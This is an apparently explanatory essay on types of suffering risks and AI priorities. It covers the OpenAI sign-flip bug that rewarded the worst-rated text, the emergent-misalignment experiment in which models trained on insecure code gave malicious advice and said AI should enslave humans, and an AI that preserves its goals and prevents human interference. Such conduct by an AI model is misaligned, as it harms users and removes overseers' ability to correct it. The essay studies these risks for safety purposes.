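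In MisconfiguredMinds, by contrast, the AI intends to create the minds that suffer but doesn't intend their suffering. A nurse who injects poison, believing it is medicine, likewise intends the injection but not the poisoning. Tomasik himself calls the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds "only incidental". DiGiovanni writes that an AI with a flawed conception of happiness could "intentionally" maximise the number of suffering minds, which would make the s-risk agential. Tomasik's reading fits Baumann's definitions better, and it means that near misses can be agential or incidental.

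The AI's aim is also a better guide to how bad the outcome would be. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind or per unit of resources in MisconfiguredMinds, because nothing is optimising for it. To illustrate the danger of SignFlip, he supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that cares about suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while a sign flip would create all the suffering possible. A chance of a sign flip greater than one in a million would therefore make the AI's concern harmful on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and says he has no settled opinion on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall.

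A real sign error occurred at OpenAI when Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. In simplified form, the training was meant to maximise r − βK, where r is the predicted rating, K measures how far the model has drifted from its original, natural-sounding text, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives −r + βK, which rewards drifting and would normally produce incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model maximised −r − βK and learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

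The people rating the text were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages. The model soon wrote only such passages, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented it by letting any rater stop the training.

The incident shows that a small coding error can turn a record of what people dislike into a target, but not that the model wanted to upset anyone. If a system has no intentions of its own, only the intentions of the people who build or use it can count, and the sign error was an accident. SignFlip is therefore agential only if we assume that a future AI could have intentions in the relevant sense. A sadist ordering an obedient AI to torture simulated people is an agential case without that assumption, because the human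 intends the harm. Both cases fit the rule that an s-risk is agential if any powerful agent that helps to bring it about intends the harm.

That rule puts SignFlip in the same type as the sadist, although very different people could prevent each. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* uses other categories: human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI that is misaligned, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. These would separate the sadist, who misuses an AI, from SignFlip, where the AI is misaligned. They would also group SignFlip with an AI that causes suffering only as a side effect of making paperclips, a case that Baumann's types keep separate. A regulator deciding whom to supervise may find the categories based on control more useful, but Baumann's types give more information about whether anything is trying to make the suffering worse.

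### Are the types exhaustive and mutually exclusive?

The three types cover every case if it is always possible to say whether a powerful agent caused the suffering and, if so, whether the agent intended it. This requires a broader incidental type than Baumann's wording allows, because it has to include suffering that agents cause unknowingly. The type then covers all suffering that agents cause unintentionally, whether by producing cheap meat or by launching a badly sterilised space probe.

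A single harm with a single cause belongs to only one type, but a whole scenario often includes more than one. An interstellar war might involve sentient workers who suffer in weapons factories (incidental), prisoners whom a government tortures to make good on a threat (agential), and wild animals whom nobody helps because the fighting uses up all the resources (natural). Even a single harm can have two motives, as when a prison owner underfeeds prisoners both to save money and because he thinks they deserve to go hungry.

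Such overlaps matter little in a classification meant for exploration, because they only lead researchers to come across a scenario twice, while a gap could lead them to miss one. Overlaps matter more when comparing how much expected suffering each type contains. Anyone who compared the types by adding up their scenarios would count the interstellar war three times unless they divided its suffering between the types.

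## How the types guide priorities in work on AI

The first question Baumann leaves to further research is which type of s-risk holds the most expected suffering, meaning the amount of suffering in an outcome multiplied by its probability. The classification gives neither the amount nor the probability, because it only describes how suffering comes about.

### Why the types give no ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose an incidental s-risk has a 2% chance and would contain 1 unit of suffering, while an agential s-risk has a 0.1% chance but would contain 50 units because someone is trying to make it as bad as possible. A research team can work on either one, and its work would reduce the probability of that risk by a relative 1%, for example from 2% to 1.98%.

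| S-risk (invented figures) | Probability | Units of suffering | Expected suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 2% | 1 | 0.02 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0002 |
| Agential | 0.1% | 50 | 0.001 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.0005 |
| Agential, less severe | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0001 |

If the agential s-risk would cause 50 units of suffering, the team does more good by working on it than on the incidental one. At 10 units, working on the incidental s-risk does more good, and at 20 units the two options do equal good. Nobody can estimate the suffering in a hypothetical interstellar war closely enough to know whether it is above or below 20 units.

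The 1% is just as uncertain. If the team could cut the incidental probability by 3% of its current value, it would prevent 0.0006 units, more than it would by working on the agential s-risk, even at 50. Neglect affects this percentage because, as DiGiovanni explains, others are less likely to have already taken the best opportunities in a neglected field. DiGiovanni considers conflict between AI systems neglected even compared with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

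Baumann ranks natural s-risks lowest because of evidence about the universe, not because of how they are defined. The distinction between agential and incidental s-risks is more useful for deciding how to reduce a risk than for deciding which risk to work on. For example, a carried-out threat (agential) and a badly run industry (incidental) might cause the same amount of suffering, but a better way of settling disputes would prevent only the suffering from the threat.

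### Work on agential s-risks

In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) says that threats, whether for extortion or in an escalating conflict, are among the most plausible causes of worst-case outcomes. He therefore recommends research on bargaining, both its foundations in game theory and ways to change the circumstances in which future agents will meet. Much of this work belongs to cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems that seem safe individually can produce bad outcomes when they interact. For example, two systems may fail to reach a deal because they have different but reasonable ideas of what is fair.

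Even the ability to make firm promises can cause trouble. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses AI systems that can bind themselves in ways humans cannot. In one example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out, which would leave their successors with incompatible demands totaling 120% of the resource.

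A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Surrogate goals are one version. A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent so that threats target it and not what the agent originally cared about. Suppose an AI protects a population of digital minds, and a rival wants some of its computers. The mechanism would work like this:

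1. Before any dispute, the AI's designers give it a dislike of something harmless, such as blue glass cubes. They set the strength of the dislike so that a million new cubes are as bad, to the AI, as the torture of a thousand minds.
2. They let others inspect the change, so the rival knows that the AI will respond to either threat in the same way.
3. The rival threatens to make a million cubes. It gives up no bargaining power by choosing cubes over torture, and cubes may be cheaper to make.
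4. If the AI gives in, the rival gets the computers, as it would have done before. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the result is a heap of glass.

The AI must dislike cubes by the right amount. If it cares less about cubes than about torture, the rival will go back to threatening torture. If it gives in to cube threats more readily than to torture threats, or if cubes are so easy to make that more rivals threaten it, it will lose more computers than before. The rival must also believe that the dislike is real and will last. A surrogate goal offers no protection from a sadist, who wants the suffering itself.

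DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda calls safe Pareto improvements unusually robust because they lower the cost of conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agents to agree on what is fair. But agents might not adopt them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three obstacles: an incentive to make higher demands, what the choice signals about an agent's aggressiveness, and the problem of choosing one improvement among several. In the example, a rival that risks only a heap of glass has less reason to moderate its demands.

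The risks posed by sadists and vengeful rulers call for other measures. Althaus and Baumann proposed safeguards against malevolent leaders. DiGiovanni also recommends that AI laboratories protect their systems from hackers and strengthen their internal checks and balances, so that no malevolent person gains sole control of a powerful AI. Baumann points out that societies already deter extortion by banning it. He wants legal research on how such bans could also bind nations, multinational companies and new kinds of actor. He also suggests that a United Nations convention could outlaw the use of AI for threats, but admits that the rule of law might break down in the extreme situations that worry him most.

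### Work on incidental s-risks

Preventing incidental s-risks means either making the suffering easier to avoid or making powerful people care more about it. Moral circle expansion, the effort to extend moral concern to more kinds of sentient beings, takes the second approach. If companies and governments took the interests of artificial minds seriously, they would be less willing to run an economy that relies on suffering workers.

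Baumann and DiGiovanni both support moral circle expansion with reservations. Baumann worries that a campaign for it might provoke a lasting backlash, or even a severe conflict involving altruists. DiGiovanni describes two further ways it could backfire. People who come to see artificial minds as valuable in themselves may create many more of them, and some of those minds may have miserable lives. Also, if an AI trained to care about more kinds of beings turned out to be a near miss and increased the suffering it was meant to reduce, it would have more victims.

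Rozas replies that these outcomes seem much less plausible than ones in which moral circle expansion does a lot of good. He may be right, but expected suffering also depends on how bad each outcome is, and near misses might be extremely bad. The reply is stronger against the worry about backlash, because advocates can choose how to campaign. Baumann recommends avoiding needlessly controversial tactics. He also recommends promoting the view that preventing suffering has priority, which would counter the temptation to create minds without regard to how they fare.

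Alignment looks like an obvious remedy for incidental s-risks caused by AI. DiGiovanni argues that an uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of computations that involve suffering for its own purposes and be more prone to start conflicts. Preventing this would give people time to decide how to settle space without causing suffering.

DiGiovanni nevertheless concludes that work on alignment is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, for three reasons:

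- Most people's values may not rule out great suffering among digital minds. An AI that shares human enthusiasm for life might spread sentient beings across space without making sure that their lives are good.
- An AI that reliably obeys its owner would also obey a malevolent owner.
- A small improvement in alignment could turn an AI that is indifferent to suffering into a near miss.

The last two reasons mostly concern agential s-risks, so alignment could reduce one type while increasing another. In the invented example, suppose an alignment research programme lowers the incidental probability from 2% to 1.8% and raises the agential one from 0.1% to 0.105%. The programme then prevents 0.002 expected units of incidental suffering. If the agential s-risk contains 50 units, the programme adds 0.0025 expected units of agential suffering and does harm on balance. If it contains 10, the programme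 adds only 0.0005 and is clearly worthwhile.

This is a reason to be cautious about alignment, not to oppose it. It is also a reason to combine alignment with measures against malevolent owners and sign errors, which would reduce the agential risks and keep most of the benefit. DiGiovanni also suggests that preventing s-risks may require only part of full alignment, such as steering an AI's preferences broadly, for instance away from spite. That would be easier than making it want exactly what people want.

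### Broad measures against targeted work on AI

Some measures work against several types of s-risk, such as coordination between AI laboratories, one of DiGiovanni's examples. Companies racing to build the first general AI have an incentive to skip precautions that guard against rare disasters but don't improve a product's ordinary performance. Their systems might then be badly aligned, which could lead to incidental s-risks. Agential s-risks could also arise if systems trained separately have incompatible standards for bargaining.

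Baumann would also work on conditions that have little to do with AI. He uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes s-risks more likely or more severe without being an s-risk itself. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) lists advanced technological capabilities, a lack of efforts at prevention, inadequate security and law enforcement, and polarised or diverging values, as well as combinations of these. The analogy is with medicine, where a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise have developed.

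Baumann offers more concrete remedies for polarisation than for any other factor, including voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting. He argues that polarised societies find it harder to reach fair compromises and that tribalism makes conflicts worse, so polarisation is directly connected to agential s-risks. DiGiovanni connects it to the other types, arguing that in a political system that favours compromise, even a minority that cares about animals or artificial minds could win them some protection, and a little protection might prevent much of the suffering.

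Baumann also makes a strong case for capacity building, which means putting compassionate people in the future in a better position to reduce suffering than anyone is now. It includes building a stable community, developing its ideas and learning more about how suffering can arise. Capacity building is the obvious response to unknown s-risks, because nobody can design a surrogate goal for a danger that nobody has imagined. People who are alert to suffering may still notice such a danger when it appears.

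DiGiovanni argues that an intervention on a few well-understood factors, such as targeted work on AI, has fewer ways of going wrong than one that changes a whole society. But a targeted plan depends on a particular account of how the future will go, and people can easily overestimate the plan by forgetting something important.

The choice between the two depends largely on what someone expects of AI. Baumann writes that advanced AI "may or may not be an exceptionally important lever" on the long-term future. He adds that the most promising ways to govern it may be indirect, such as improving international relations. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) stresses that later decisions will probably undo most of what people can affect now, unless something locks it in.

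DiGiovanni expects that AI could do that. An AI with lasting goals has a reason to preserve them, because a successor with other goals would do less to achieve them. If such an AI defeated its competitors and prevented humans from interfering, its goals could shape the future for a very long time. The people who trained it would have had far more influence than later generations. So Baumann's doubt is reasonable if lock-in is unlikely or distant. Someone who expects lock-in soon has good reason to prefer targeted work, because a movement that takes fifty years to mature would arrive too late.

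### Whether s-risks are too improbable

A more basic objection is that s-risks are so unlikely that nobody should give them priority. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hilton guesses, without giving a number, that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, which is part of why the organisation concentrates on extinction. The guess covers only outcomes worse than extinction, and Hilton considers it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially on a vastly larger scale than Earth has seen so far. Baumann's definition also includes some futures that are good overall, so s-risks in his sense must be at least as likely as those in Hilton's guess and could be much more likely.

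Rozas reports that Baumann's book puts the probability of s-risks at no lower than one in a thousand. Rozas objects to the reasoning that turns such a probability into a priority. If people should always maximise expected value, then any chance of an s-risk, however tiny, could outweigh everything else, provided the s-risk was bad enough. Philosophers call this implication fanaticism, a term unrelated here to fanatical ideologies. Rozas writes that Baumann accepts the implication and overlooks the problem throughout the book.

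Baumann had discussed the danger in a 2020 article, two years before the book came out. He warned of the "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascal's reasoning, in which a minuscule chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary loss. He recommended a moderate focus on worst cases and called further work on s-risks valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

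The problem also arises outside s-risks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that it arises for any "reckless" theory, meaning one that recommends giving up a sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous one, whether or not the theory uses expected values. The alternative is a "timid" theory, which rules out taking slightly greater risks even for vastly greater gains, and that has strange consequences too. Rozas himself says that no good non-fanatical alternative to expected value theory exists yet.

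One in a thousand is not a Pascalian probability, since people insure their homes against dangers about that unlikely. If Baumann's lower bound of 0.001 is sound, his case doesn't need fanaticism, though it would if the true figure were one in a trillion. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the lower bound, which is based on Baumann's judgment rather than measurement.

*Non-Negligible*, an undated essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that s-risks are too probable to ignore because they could arise in many independent ways, which makes the chance that at least one occurs much higher than the chance of any particular one. For instance, industrial animal farming could still spread even if digital minds proved impossible.

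If ten pathways to an s-risk are independent and each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. But many of the pathways depend on the same earlier events, such as the settlement of space, so they aren't fully independent. If DiGiovanni is right that every s-risk requires powerful agents who lack enough motivation to prevent it, all of the pathways share a precondition.

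This weakens the argument more if the precondition is unlikely. Suppose the precondition has a 10% chance and, if it holds, each of ten pathways has an independent 1% chance. Each pathway still has a 0.1% chance overall, and the combined chance is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^10), or about 0.96%, almost as high as before. If the precondition instead has a 0.2% chance and each pathway then has a 50% chance, each pathway again has a 0.1% chance overall. But the combined chance is just under 0.2%, because it can never exceed the chance of the precondition, however many pathways there are.

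The essay's other main argument is that the mechanisms behind s-risks are familiar, because each of Baumann's three types has precedents on Earth. This makes s-risks harder to dismiss as science fiction, especially incidental ones, since factory farming continues. But the precedents show only that the mechanisms work on one planet. They are little evidence of whether anyone will settle space or create artificial minds, and the astronomical scale of s-risks depends on that.

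### What the two organisations now work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on AI. In February 2025, Taylor and Cook (2025) explained in *2025 Plans* that many promising technical measures against s-risks depend on the AI safety community, leading AI companies and government safety institutes, so the organisation planned to build expertise and relationships there. By the end of that year, it had settled on two lines of research: studying undesirable personas in language models and promoting safe Pareto improvements (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, 2025).

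A persona here is a set of character traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. The research builds on an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, including staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk. They trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, even in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code affected what the models learned.

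The Center is interested in traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, according to its summary of the agenda. Its researchers have developed a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. The model then shows much less of the trait, perhaps because it has learned to connect the trait with the instruction instead of changing its behaviour in general. These experiments show how bad traits can spread from narrow training and how to limit this, though a model that gives malicious advice need not have any lasting wish to cause suffering.

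The Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed this work to malevolent personas in the first half of 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). It also published DiGiovanni's agenda on safe Pareto improvements and began to test whether AI models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. A staff shortage has slowed the work on safe Pareto improvements, so the Center planned an online course for August to train more people. The Center also studies how its own interventions might backfire.

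Both lines of work fit Baumann's agential type. Malicious personas could lead an AI to cause harm for its own sake, and failed bargaining could lead it to cause harm as a means to another end. Neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 update uses the three types, however. The review's stated reason for studying malicious personas is that they are an especially concerning alignment failure from an s-risk standpoint, and it supports safe Pareto improvements as a way to prevent catastrophic conflict.

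The Center for Reducing Suffering appears not to have published a comparable plan for 2025 or 2026. Its essay *Non-Negligible* uses the three types to argue that s-risks deserve attention at all, but does not divide its recommendations by type. The essay ends by recommending governance frameworks for advanced technologies, as well as institutions that can resist the lock-in of harmful values, which is close to the broad programme Baumann set out in 2021.
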